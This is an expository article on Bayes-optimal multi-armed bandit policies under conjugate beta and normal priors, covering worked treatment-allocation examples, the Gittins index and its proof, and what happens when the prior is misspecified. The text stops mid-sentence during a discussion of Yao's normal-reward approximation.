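# Bayes-optimal bandit policies for conjugate priors, and what happens when the prior is unknown

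## The bandit problem, conjugate priors and what it means for a prior to be unknown

In a bandit problem, a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among several options without knowing in advance how rewarding each one is. Statisticians call the options arms, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and each choice a pull. A pull yields a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, and the decision-maker does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) introduces the model with the example of a doctor who has several treatments for the same symptom, does not know how well any of them works, and must pick one for each patient as they arrive.

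Every treatment she gives is also an experiment. If she always uses the treatment with the best record so far, she may settle on a poor one because a better one did not work for its first patient or two. If she keeps testing all of them, she continues to give patients treatments she has good reason to think are inferior. Researchers call this the conflict between exploration and exploitation, or between learning and earning. A firm testing versions of a web page faces the same conflict.

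Suppose, though, that the doctor can put a probability distribution, called a prior, on the unknown success rates before she treats anyone. The conflict then has an exact solution, the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward when the possible success rates are weighted by the prior. If the arms are independent, so that results on one carry no information about another, and later rewards are discounted geometrically, this policy has a simple form, the Gittins index. But the policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for that prior, and in most applications somebody had to make the prior up, borrow it or estimate it. In those cases a policy can lose its guarantee and still collect nearly all the available reward.

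### Updating a conjugate prior

When each arm pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the usual prior for its unknown success probability θ is the beta distribution. This distribution has density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) and mean α/(α+β). The probability of s successes and f failures in a given order is θ^s · (1−θ)^f. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so it is a beta distribution with parameters α+s and β+f. A prior is conjugate to the reward distribution when the posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior. The numbers α and β, which specify a member of the family, are called hyperparameters.

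So α and β act as counts. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), a survey of several disciplines' work on the problem, treats them as pseudo-observations, meaning successes and failures credited to an arm before the start, and gives formulas for turning an estimate into such counts. Suppose a pilot study suggests a success rate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then α+β = (0.3 × 0.7)/0.1² − 1 = 20, so α = 6 and β = 14, and the pilot evidence counts as much as data from twenty patients. The conventional choice is α = β = 1, the uniform distribution. One success moves the uniform prior's mean from 1/2 to 2/3, but moves the mean of Beta(6, 14) only from 0.30 to 0.33.

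For continuous rewards, the standard pair is a normal prior for the arm's mean, with mean m and variance v, and normal noise with known variance σ². The log prior and the log likelihood are both quadratic in the unknown mean, so their sum is too, and the posterior is normal. The posterior precision, which is one divided by the variance, is 1/v from the prior plus 1/σ² for each reward. The posterior mean is the average of m and the rewards, weighted by those precisions. With m = 0, v = 4 and σ² = 1, a single reward of 5 gives a posterior precision of 1.25 and a posterior mean of 4. With v = 1, the same reward moves the mean only to 2.5. The posterior variance depends on the number of pulls but not on the rewards, whereas the variance of a beta posterior depends on both.

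Conjugate priors make the calculations easier, but Bayes' rule and the definition of a Bayes-optimal policy work for any prior. With a conjugate prior, a couple of numbers per arm summarise all past observations. For success-or-failure arms with a finite horizon, a computer can then list every possible state and work backwards through the list to find an optimal policy.

### Learning against earning, with two patients left

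The conflict appears even with two pulls. Treatment B has the prior Beta(52, 48), roughly what we would have after a hundred earlier patients, with a mean of 0.52. Treatment A is new and has the uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5. Giving B to both patients yields 1.04 expected successes. Starting with B cannot change the second choice, because even a failure would lower B's mean only to 0.515, still above A's. Giving A to the first patient yields 0.5 expected successes from that patient. If A succeeds, its mean rises to 2/3 and the second patient gets A as well; if it fails, its mean drops to 1/3 and the second patient gets B. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.52 = 1.093. A is therefore the better first choice despite its lower expected success rate, because its result can change which treatment the second patient gets.

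The value of such information depends on how much future remains in which to use it, which the literature models in two ways. With a fixed horizon H, the decision-maker maximises the expected sum of H rewards. With discounting, the sequence is endless and she maximises the expected value of X₁ + γX₂ + γ²X₃ + …, where Xₜ is the t-th reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95 the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 20, and discounting can also be interpreted as a probability of 0.95 that the problem continues after each pull. The best choice depends on the number of pulls left under a fixed horizon, but not under geometric discounting, because the remaining future is then the same in every period.

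### Average reward under a prior, and regret at one truth

Both objectives contain an expectation, and it can mean two things. A Bayesian averages over the luck of the individual rewards and also over the possible truths. The alternative is to hold the truth fixed and average over luck alone. Researchers who do this usually report regret, which Kaufmann and Garivier define as

R(H) = H·μ* − E[X₁ + … + X_H],

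where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm. The same quantity results from taking each inferior arm's shortfall from μ*, multiplying it by the expected number of pulls of that arm, and adding up.

In the two-patient example, 1.093 is an average over A's possible success rates, with B's rate fixed at 0.52. If A's rate is 0.8, trying A first has a regret of 0.056, compared with 0.56 for staying with B. If A's rate is 0.3, the Bayes-optimal policy of trying A first does worse, with a regret of 0.286, while staying with B has none. This is consistent with the policy being optimal on average. Jacko lists it as a myth of the field that a Bayes-optimal design is also optimal by the non-Bayesian measure.

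Averaged over the prior, H·μ* is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest average regret. The disagreement comes from not averaging over the possible true parameter values, rather than from switching from reward to regret.

Comparing policies at a single truth is uninformative, because always pulling A has zero regret wherever A is best. Anyone who declines to specify a prior therefore needs another way to cover many truths at once. One way is to consider the worst case. Kaufmann and Garivier cite a bound showing that every policy on K success-or-failure arms has regret of at least about √(KH)/20 at some truth. Another way is to require low regret at every truth in the long run. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that if a policy's regret grows more slowly than every power of H at every truth, the policy must pull each inferior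 arm at least about log(H)/d times. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when that arm's rewards are easier to tell from the best arm's.

### From Thompson to Gittins

The first paper on the problem, by the Yale biostatistician William R. Thompson in 1933, took a Bayesian approach to assigning treatments to patients. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated its proposal. If P is the current probability that the first treatment is better, the experimenter should give it to a fraction P of the patients, instead of using both equally up to some point and then dropping one entirely. To avoid the arithmetic, he shuffled ball bearings, some of them dulled, in a triangular box. The order in which they lined up selected the first treatment with exactly the probability P that follows from uniform priors. He then tested the rule at failure rates he fixed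 himself, rather than drawing them from the prior. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, four runs of 40 trials used the worse treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. When the failure rates were 3/4 and 1/2, two runs of 100 trials used the worse one 23 and 14 times.

The rule is now known as Thompson sampling. Before every pull, the decision-maker draws one set of parameters from the posterior and pulls the arm that would be best if those parameters were the true ones. Each arm is therefore chosen with the posterior probability that it is the best one, which is why some call the method probability matching, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains. In the two-patient example, it gives A to the first patient with probability 0.48, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy always does so. Thompson sampling does not look ahead. With the same beliefs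 and only one patient left, it would still choose A 48 per cent of the time, although A has the lower mean and no later patient could benefit from the experiment. The method can therefore fall short of the optimum even with the correct prior, as *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) also notes.

Robbins (1952), apparently unaware of Thompson's work, posed the problem again without a prior. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* imagines two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head, and measures the long-run loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". Picking one coin at random and keeping it forever can lose 50 cents a toss. Keeping a coin after a head and switching after a tail loses at most 17.2 cents a toss, and the worst case is a pair of coins that land heads with probabilities 0 and 0.586. Robbins also described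 a rule that brings the long-run loss per toss to zero for every pair of coins. The rule is to toss the coin with the better average so far, but to go back to each coin at fixed and increasingly rare times.

In 1956 Richard Bellman continued the Bayesian work by studying the case of one known and one unknown arm with discounted rewards. He proposed solving it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, but exact answers remained hard to get. In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that, when rewards are discounted, the decision-maker can score each arm separately and pull the one with the highest score.

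Jacko sorts the theory that followed into three schools. Donald Berry's school deals mainly with finite horizons, and Gittins's with discounted infinite horizons. In both, the horizon or the discount factor determines how much reward to give up for learning. Robbins's school studies average reward over infinite time and first requires complete learning, which means that a policy must eventually identify the better arm with probability one. It compares the reward lost while learning only among policies that meet this requirement.

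### Ways for a prior to be unknown

Robbins's school can do without a prior. The other two cannot, and complaints that the prior is unknown cover several different troubles.

The decision-maker may have the right family of priors but the wrong hyperparameters. For example, the success rates of new treatments in some field might follow Beta(6, 14) while the doctor uses the uniform Beta(1, 1). Once an arm has been tried many times, this error has little effect on its estimated success rate, because the observed counts far outnumber the pseudo-counts. The harm comes earlier, when the wrong prior affects which arms the doctor tries often enough to collect that much data.

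The assumed family may also be wrong. If most new treatments do almost nothing and a few work well, the success rates might have one peak near 0.1 and another near 0.7, and no beta distribution has that shape. The arms may also depend on each other. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who introduced the name "two-armed bandit" in 1956, studied a decision-maker who knows both success rates but not which arm has which. A success on one arm is then evidence that the other has the lower rate, which independent priors cannot express. They proved that when the two rates add up to one, the optimal policy is to pull whichever arm currently has the higher expected reward. In that case, a success on one arm is exactly as strong evidence as a failure on the other, so both arms are equally informative and experimenting gains nothing. A decision-maker who wrongly assumed independence could give up reward on experiments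 she did not need.

A prior can have these errors only if there is a distribution it ought to match. Sometimes there is. A firm that tests thousands of web pages faces thousands of bandit problems, and the success rates across them have a real distribution, which the firm can estimate from its earlier tests. Ronald Fisher, who built much of frequentist statistics, accepted Bayesian inference only in cases like this, where the prior rests on observed relative frequencies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*.

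Often there is no such population. The first trial of a new kind of drug is not obviously a draw from any population, and anyone who wants to treat it as one has to choose which, such as all drugs, all cancer drugs, or all drugs from that laboratory. Each choice gives a different distribution, so "the true prior" may mean nothing. Formal rules for choosing a prior do not solve this problem. Harold Jeffreys worked out a rule based on invariance, but in the preface to the second edition of *Theory of Probability* he doubted that it was the only such rule "or even the best one". For a success-or-failure arm, his rule gives a Beta(½, ½) prior. After one success, the posterior mean is 3/4 under this prior and 2/3 under the uniform prior, and without a population there is no fact about which prior was correct.

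A subjective Bayesian would say that the complaint misunderstands what a prior is. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, took probability to be the logic of degrees of belief, on which every rational decision depends. On this view, a prior expresses its holder's opinion, so she cannot be ignorant of it the way she is ignorant of a success rate. If she finds Beta(1, 1) and Beta(6, 14) equally plausible, her prior is an equal mixture of the two. Any distribution over hyperparameters (a hyperprior) likewise averages out to a single prior, and a Bayes-optimal policy for that prior still exists, though it may be far harder to compute.

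Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, argued against statisticians who judge procedures with the truth held fixed. They already insist on admissibility, which means rejecting any procedure if another does at least as well whatever the truth is and better for at least one possible truth. Savage claimed that careful study of this requirement leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. His argument gives a reason to act on some prior, but it does not determine which one. Good explicitly meant the logic of belief, not its psychology, and a real doctor may hold no opinion precise enough to fix α and β.

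Nor does the subjective view stop anyone else from measuring the results. Write V(π, Q) for the expected total reward of a policy π when the truths follow a distribution Q. The doctor's policy π_P is the best one for her own prior P. A hospital that runs many trials cares about the distribution Q that treatments really follow, and what her prior costs the hospital is

V(π_Q, Q) − V(π_P, Q),

where π_Q is the best policy for Q. If P differs from Q the prior is misspecified, but the cost may still be zero. In the two-patient example the uniform prior leads the doctor to try A first. If new treatments really follow Beta(2, 2), that remains the best policy and her mistake costs nothing. If they follow Beta(6, 14), trying A first earns 0.764 successes where staying with B would earn 1.04, and she loses about a quarter of what was attainable.

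If there is no population, Q can still put all its weight on a single truth. The best policy for such a Q always pulls the best arm, so the doctor's policy falls short of it by its regret at that truth. In a survey, Jacko computes Bayes-optimal designs but compares designs mainly in this way, arguing that people who run a trial want to know how a design performs under the true success rates, even though they do not know those rates.

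## Success-or-failure arms with beta priors: the Gittins index and why it is optimal

Suppose the doctor's beta priors match the distribution her treatments come from, the treatments are independent, and she discounts later successes geometrically. The Bayes-optimal policy can then be calculated in principle, but with more than a few treatments the obvious calculation is too large to carry out, and for decades nobody knew how to avoid it.

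### Why direct calculation fails

The obvious method is dynamic programming, which assigns a value to every situation the doctor could be in. Write xᵢ for the current beta parameters of arm i, and r(xᵢ) for their mean α/(α+β), which is the expected reward of the next pull. The highest attainable expected total, F, then satisfies

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = maxᵢ { r(xᵢ) + γ · E[F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)] },

where xᵢ′ stands for arm i's parameters after one more result. The trouble is that F depends on all the arms at once. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, point out that n arms with m possible states each have mⁿ joint states.

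A single beta arm can reach 5,151 states within 100 pulls. Two arms sharing those 100 pulls have about 4.6 million joint states, three have 1.7 billion, and five have 47 trillion.

With the scores that Gittins and Jones found, the doctor needs only one number for each state of each arm and can ignore the joint states. Few people expected such a result. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats a story from the statistician Peter Whittle, in which one eminent researcher asks another what he would say if told that someone had solved the bandit problem. The other replies that the problem is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

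### Two definitions of the index

An arm with a beta prior is a Markov chain, meaning a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, write it out. From Beta(α, β), a pull leads to Beta(α+1, β) with probability α/(α+β) and to Beta(α, β+1) otherwise. The Gittins index of a state x is the highest value, over all stopping rules, of the ratio

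E[r(x₀) + γ·r(x₁) + … + γ^(τ−1)·r(x_(τ−1))] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where x₀ = x and τ is the number of pulls before stopping, which must be at least one. The numerator is discounted reward and the denominator is discounted time.

A stopping rule may depend only on results the doctor has already seen, as "stop after the second failure" does. Weber illustrates this restriction with a rhyme by David Kendall about making toast, which says to wait until the toast starts to smoke and then take seven seconds less. Nobody can follow this advice, because it requires knowing seven seconds in advance when the toast will start to smoke.

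The index divides by time because pulls spent on one arm could have gone to others. Weber illustrates this with jobs on a single machine. Suppose one job pays 10 after two days of work, another pays 18 after four days, and γ is 0.9 per day. Doing the short job first yields a discounted total of 17.67, against 17.12 for the other order. Although the short job pays less in total, it pays more per unit of discounted time (4.26 against 3.43).

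We can also define the index by giving the doctor a choice between an uncertain arm and a safe arm that yields a fixed reward λ at every pull. If she switches to the safe arm, she will stay there, because she learns nothing about the uncertain arm by pulling the safe one. The index of the uncertain arm is the λ at which she is indifferent between pulling the two arms now.

The two definitions agree. Playing the uncertain arm for τ pulls and then moving to the safe arm beats starting with the safe arm when

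E[(r(x₀) − λ) + γ(r(x₁) − λ) + … + γ^(τ−1)(r(x_(τ−1)) − λ)] > 0.

Rearranging shows that this holds when λ is below the ratio of discounted reward to discounted time for that τ. So the uncertain arm is worth pulling as long as λ is below the highest such ratio.

### A new treatment, worked by hand

For an untried treatment with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and γ = 0.9, pulling once and then stopping gives a ratio of 0.5. Pulling forever also gives 0.5, since the expected discounted reward is 5 and the discounted time is 10. The index must be higher than 0.5 because the doctor can use each result to decide whether to continue.

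One simple stopping rule is to pull once, continue forever if the pull succeeds, and stop otherwise. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5. With probability 1/2 it succeeds, the mean rises to 2/3, and the remaining pulls have a total discount weight of 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9. The expected discounted reward is therefore 0.5 + 1/2 × 9 × 2/3 = 3.5, and the expected discounted time is 1 + 1/2 × 9 = 5.5. Their ratio is 3.5/5.5, or about 0.636. This is a lower bound on the index because other stopping rules may do better.

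A better rule is to stop at the first failure, whenever it comes. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the first t pulls all succeed is 1/(t+1). The expected discounted reward is therefore ½ + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + … = 1.732, the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + … = 2.558, and the ratio of reward to time is 0.677.

The exact index, from Weber's table for γ = 0.9, is 0.7029. The doctor attains it by stopping as soon as the arm's index drops below that starting value. In this case, she can tolerate more failures as successes accumulate. She stops if the first or second pull fails, but tolerates one failure after two successes and two failures after five successes.

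A doctor with this prior and discount factor should try the new treatment even if she knows an established one works for 70 per cent of patients. If the established one works for 71 per cent, she should never try the new one.

### Calibration by backward induction

To compute an index exactly, a program can guess λ, check whether the uncertain arm is worth pulling at that λ, and adjust the guess. This is calibration, the method of Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*. Write p for α/(α+β), and V(α, β) for the expected gain from having the uncertain arm available as well as the safe one. Then

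V(α, β) = max{ p − λ + γ[p·V(α+1, β) + (1−p)·V(α, β+1)], 0 }.

The zero corresponds to taking the safe arm forever. Because the recursion never ends, Edwards cuts it off after N pulls and assumes that the doctor learns nothing after that. At the cut-off, V is the larger of (p − λ)/(1 − γ) and zero, and the program works backwards from there.

With N = 2 and a guess of λ = 0.65 for the Beta(1, 1) arm, the mean after two successes is 0.75, so V is 0.1 × 10 = 1. After any other pair of results the mean is at most 0.5, so V is zero. After a single success, V is 0.667 − 0.65 + 0.9 × ⅔ × 1 = 0.617, and after a single failure it is zero. At the start, pulling the arm gains 0.5 − 0.65 + 0.9 × ½ × 0.617 = 0.128. This is positive, so the index is above 0.65. The same steps with λ = 0.7 give −0.08, so with this cut-off the break-even payment lies between 0.65 and 0.7.

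Solving for the break-even payment gives 0.636 when N = 1, matching the hand calculation, then 0.681 when N = 2 and 0.695 when N = 3. The values approach 0.703 from below because each cut-off restricts the available stopping rules.

Edwards's software starts with lower and upper bounds that are quick to compute, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. The lower bound comes from a formula in the source file *R/bmab.R* and is exactly 3.5/5.5 for this arm. The upper bound, 0.753, is what the break-even payment would be if a success on the first pull immediately revealed the arm's true success rate. Eleven halvings locate the index to within 0.0001.

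These calculations take little computing time. A cut-off at N = 200 involves 20,301 states for each guess, and Edwards computed indices for 5,151 starting states to an accuracy of 0.0001 in just over four minutes on one processor. He wrote the software because many people believed the index was too hard to compute, which is wrong for success-or-failure arms. Small numerical errors also do little harm, because they change the doctor's choice only when two arms have nearly equal indices, and choosing the wrong one then makes little difference to the expected reward.

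The published values below for γ = 0.9 are Weber's. Those for γ = 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 paper via a glossary entry, *Gittens Index* (2019), which misspells his name.

| Current distribution | Mean | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
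| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.576 | 0.635 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | 0.661 | 0.707 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.250 | 0.318 | 0.380 |
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.601 |

The index always exceeds the mean. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) calls the difference the learning component, because it reflects how uncertain the arm's success probability is and how much pulling the arm could reduce that uncertainty. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.203 for Beta(1, 1), 0.135 for Beta(2, 2), 0.101 for Beta(3, 3) and 0.045 for Beta(8, 8), although all four have a mean of one half. It is smaller at γ = 0.75, because the future rewards that the information could improve count for less.

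The learning component can reverse the ranking of two arms. Weber compares Beta(2, 3) with Beta(6, 7). Their means are 0.400 and 0.462, but at γ = 0.9 their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the optimal policy pulls the arm with the lower mean.

Weber's slides and the glossary entry both describe the counts in these tables as observed successes and failures, but the counts are beta parameters, which include the prior's pseudo-counts. An arm that starts from a uniform prior and has two successes and one failure is therefore in state Beta(3, 2). Its index at γ = 0.75 is 0.661, not the 0.747 that the glossary entry gives for two wins in three pulls.

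### Why pulling the highest index is optimal

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives the easiest proof to follow. Gittins had interchanged the order of pulls and compared the totals, while Weber imagined a gambler who pays for each pull and keeps the rewards.

A casino charges a gambler a fixed amount λ for each pull of an arm that starts in state x, and he may stop whenever he likes. Paying λ for a pull has the same effect on his profit as giving up a safe payment of λ, so the index G(x) is the highest charge at which he is willing to play. At that charge, no stopping rule has a positive expected profit, but he can break even by playing until the arm's index first falls below G(x).

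At that moment he would rather quit. Suppose the casino then lowers the charge to the arm's new index, which is just enough to keep him, and never raises it again, even if the index recovers. Weber calls this the prevailing charge, and it equals the lowest index the arm has had so far. For example, if a Beta(1, 1) arm gives a success, a failure, a success and a failure, its index at γ = 0.9 goes from 0.703 to 0.800, 0.635, 0.707 and 0.601. The prevailing charge stays at 0.703 after the first success, falls to 0.635 after the first failure, stays there after the second success, and falls to 0.601 after the second failure.

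Now let the gambler choose among n such arms, each with its own prevailing charge. He still cannot make an expected profit. On any one arm, each stretch at a constant charge begins in a state for which that charge is fair, so no stopping rule gives him an expected profit over the stretch. Leaving an arm in the middle of a stretch and returning later does not help. Making d pulls elsewhere multiplies his later rewards and charges on that arm by γ^d, which in expectation is the same as quitting the arm for good with probability 1 − γ^d, and quitting at random cannot produce a profit when no stopping rule does. Under any policy, expected discounted rewards therefore cannot exceed expected discounted charges.

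The gambler pays the most in discounted charges by always pulling the arm with the highest prevailing charge. This works because the charges on each arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results, not on when he pulls it. In Weber's example, one arm has charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has charges 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Under this policy the gambler pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on in descending order. No other order gives a larger sum over the first k pulls, for any k, so none gives a larger discounted total.

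Pulling the arm with the highest index produces exactly this order. An arm the gambler has left, or not yet tried, has an index equal to its prevailing charge. The arm he is playing has an index at least as high as its prevailing charge, and he leaves it only after the index has fallen to a new low. Every stretch he begins therefore runs to the point at which he breaks even, and his expected rewards equal his expected charges. If π is any policy and π* is the index policy, it follows that

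rewards(π) ≤ charges(π) ≤ charges(π*) = rewards(π*).

A doctor who pays no charges receives the same rewards as the gambler, so the index policy is optimal for the doctor too.

Other proofs bring out different features. Whittle guessed a formula for the optimal total and showed that it satisfies the dynamic-programming equation. Scully and Terenin give his formula a probabilistic reading. Run each arm separately, continuing after every pull with probability γ, and let Γᵢ be the lowest index that arm i has during its run. The optimal expected total is

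F(x₁, …, xₙ) = E[max(Γ₁, …, Γₙ)] / (1 − γ).

The joint problem that seemed to need trillions of values thus comes down to the highest of n independent random numbers.

*A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives an elementary argument for arms with finitely many states. Proofs of this type show that an arm in the state with the highest index should take priority, then remove that state from the problem and repeat the argument. Scully and Terenin note that the approach is hard to extend to infinitely many states, and a beta arm has infinitely many.

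### Where the proof uses each condition

The proof assumes that the arms are independent, so the sequence of charges on each arm depends only on that arm's results. If a success on treatment A were also evidence about treatment B, B's fair charge would change even while B was not being played. The gambler could also use A's results to decide when to play B, and so profit from a charge that ignored them. The theorem therefore fails when arms share uncertainty, a case covered in a later section.

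An arm must stay the same while it is not being played. If bacteria lost their resistance to one antibiotic while the doctor prescribed another, the charge that was fair when she stopped using the first drug would be too low when she returned to it. Researchers call arms that change even when nobody plays them "restless".

Merging the charges into a single descending sequence assumes one pull per period. If the doctor treats several patients at once, the index rule is in general only an approximation. The theorem also assumes that her only decision about an arm is whether to pull it, so it doesn't cover the case where she also chooses the dose. According to Scully and Terenin, the best choice inside an arm can depend on the other arms, in which case a score computed from one arm alone is not enough.

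Discounting must be geometric, so that pulling other arms shrinks all of an arm's later rewards in the same proportion. Otherwise a delay is no longer equivalent to quitting at random, and the gambler may gain from careful timing. A fixed horizon doesn't meet this condition, because a delay pushes some pulls past the end and leaves others at full value.

The index theorem can fail with other weights. Kleinberg shows that the theorem is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning here that adding another arm never reverses the choice between two existing ones. Suppose the first two rewards have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Arm A either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. With probability 2/7, arm B always succeeds; otherwise, it succeeds half the time. If these are the only arms, starting with A yields 1.321 expected successes and starting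 with B yields 1.286. With a safe arm worth 0.65 per pull also available, starting with A yields 1.325, starting with B yields 1.339, and starting with the safe arm yields 1.3. Adding the safe arm changes the best first pull from A to B, which cannot happen under a rule that scores each arm separately.

*Known transition probabilities.* Every index in the table depends on the probability of moving from each state to the next. A beta arm's next result is a success with probability α/(α+β), so the prior's two starting counts determine all the later transition probabilities. The theorem requires the doctor to know how likely each result is given the results so far, but not any treatment's success rate. Scully and Terenin stress that in problems of this kind the decision-maker already has the full probability model and learns only by conditioning on what she observes.

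The proof shows that the index policy is optimal when success rates follow the assumed prior. If they follow a different distribution, the charges are no longer fair and the proof does not apply. Suppose the doctor assigns the uniform prior to treatments whose success rates actually follow Beta(6, 14). At γ = 0.9 she computes an index of 0.703 for an untried treatment, but Edwards's bounds place the correct index between 0.32 and 0.38. She will therefore experiment with an untried treatment instead of using an established one that works for 65 per cent of patients, although the established one is the better choice. The theorem by itself puts no limit on the reward lost through such mistakes.

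The lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* say that machine-learning researchers look beyond the Gittins index because they want guarantees that hold even when the prior is misspecified, and methods that can handle complicated priors. Scully and Terenin agree that the optimality theorem is "rather fragile", but they caution against giving up the index wherever the theorem fails. In several problems that don't meet the theorem's conditions, index policies are provably close to optimal or perform very well in experiments.

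### What conjugacy contributes

The theorem does not require conjugacy. *Bandit theory, part I* states it for any prior that is a product of separate priors, one for each arm. For a general prior, the state of an arm is the whole posterior distribution. The prevailing-charge argument requires only that pulling the arm moves it from one posterior to another with probabilities that Bayes' rule determines.

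Because the beta prior is conjugate, an arm's state is just two numbers, α and β, and its chance of success is α/(α+β). Success-or-failure arms would be manageable even without conjugacy, because under any prior the posterior depends only on the numbers of successes and failures so far. A program could still work backwards through the same triangle of states, but it would have to find each chance of success by integrating over θ. Conjugacy matters more for other kinds of reward, where without it the posterior may depend on every past observation separately. Even with conjugacy, continuous rewards bring a continuum of states, as in the normal case discussed later.

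A mixture of beta distributions lies between these cases and covers many priors that a single beta cannot express. Suppose that 80 per cent of new treatments do little, with success rates following Beta(2, 18), which has mean 0.1, and that 20 per cent work well, with rates following Beta(14, 6), which has mean 0.7. An untried treatment then has a 0.22 chance of success. To update, the doctor adds each result to the counts of both components, multiplies each component's weight by the probability it gave to that result, and rescales the weights to sum to one. After one success, the weight on the good group rises from 0.20 to 0.64 and the chance of another success from 0.22 to 0.51. If the first result is a failure instead, the chance of success falls to 0.14.

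The success and failure counts still determine everything, including the weights, so the program visits no more states than before. The rule from the hand calculation (continue forever after a success, otherwise stop) gives a lower bound of 0.41 on this arm's index at γ = 0.9, nearly twice its chance of success. The doctor should therefore try the new treatment rather than an established one that works for 40 per cent of patients, even though four out of five new treatments are probably worse.

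The index policy remains optimal only if each treatment belongs to the good or the poor group independently of the others. If all the treatments belonged to the same unknown group, a success on one would raise the doctor's estimate of the rest. Each arm by itself would still have the same mixture prior, but the arms would no longer be independent.

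## Normal rewards with normal priors: how the index depends on the prior's variance and on the horizon

A beta distribution's two counts together determine the expected reward and the uncertainty about it. A normal prior has a separate hyperparameter for each, which makes it easier to see how an error in either affects the policy. Suppose the doctor now records how far a drug lowers each patient's blood pressure, in mmHg. Responses to a drug are normally distributed with unknown mean θ and known noise variance σ², and her prior for θ is normal with mean m and variance v.

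### A mean plus a bonus

The Gittins index is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time over all stopping rules. If every reward rises by a constant, this ratio rises by the same constant under every stopping rule, and so does the index. If every reward doubles, the index doubles too, while v and σ² each grow fourfold. The index of any normal arm therefore follows from that of an arm with prior mean 0 and noise variance 1:

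G(m, v, σ², γ) = m + σ·B(n, γ), where n = σ²/v.

Here B(n, γ) is the index of an arm whose mean has the prior N(0, 1/n) and whose noise variance is 1. The number n is the prior's weight in pseudo-observations, and it goes up by one with every pull. If σ² = 100 and v = 10, for example, the prior counts as much as data from ten patients.

The posterior mean can take any value, so a normal arm has a continuum of states. But the mean enters the formula only by addition, so for each γ the doctor needs just a one-column table, indexed by n. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, used this method in simulated trials. They chose a flat prior, under which n is the number of patients treated so far and m is the average response.

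The table takes more work to compute than the one for success-or-failure arms because the backward calculation for each entry has to cover many possible posterior means. Edwards uses a grid of means spaced 0.01 apart, from the starting mean to three standard deviations above it. The grid doesn't need lower means because quitting whenever the mean falls below its starting value leaves the index unchanged. Looking 140 pulls ahead gives better than three-decimal accuracy for γ up to 0.99, and each entry takes about 12 seconds.

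The table below gives the bonus σ·B(n, γ) in mmHg for a noise standard deviation of 10. The figures are converted from Gittins's values, which Yao (2006) reprints in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*.

| Prior variance v | Pseudo-observations n | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.31 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
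| 1 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

### Why a wider prior never lowers the index

In every column the bonus increases with the prior variance. Yao proved that this holds in general, first showing that the index cannot rise when the noise variance does. Suppose one decision-maker sees rewards with noise variance 1 and another sees rewards with noise variance 4. The first can add random numbers with variance 3 to her observations and then copy any stopping rule the second might use, with the same expected reward. She can therefore do at least as well, so her index is at least as high.

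With the noise variance fixed, the bonus grows at least in proportion to the prior standard deviation √v. Multiplying both the prior variance and the noise variance by four would double the scale of the problem, and so double the bonus. If only the prior variance is multiplied by four, there is less noise than in that case. Less noise can't lower the bonus, so the bonus still at least doubles. It can grow much faster than √v. In the table, raising v from 1 to 10 multiplies √v by 3.2, but multiplies the bonus by 6.4 at γ = 0.99 and by 8.4 at γ = 0.9.

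Yao also derived an approximation that needs no table. He replaced the sequence of rewards with Brownian motion, a process that runs in continuous time, where earlier work had already characterised the best moment to stop. In continuous time the decision-maker can stop at any instant, which is an advantage that real pulls do not offer, so the resulting index is too high. Yao subtracted a correction that Herman Chernoff had worked out for a related problem. For noise variance 1 and small v, the simplest version is

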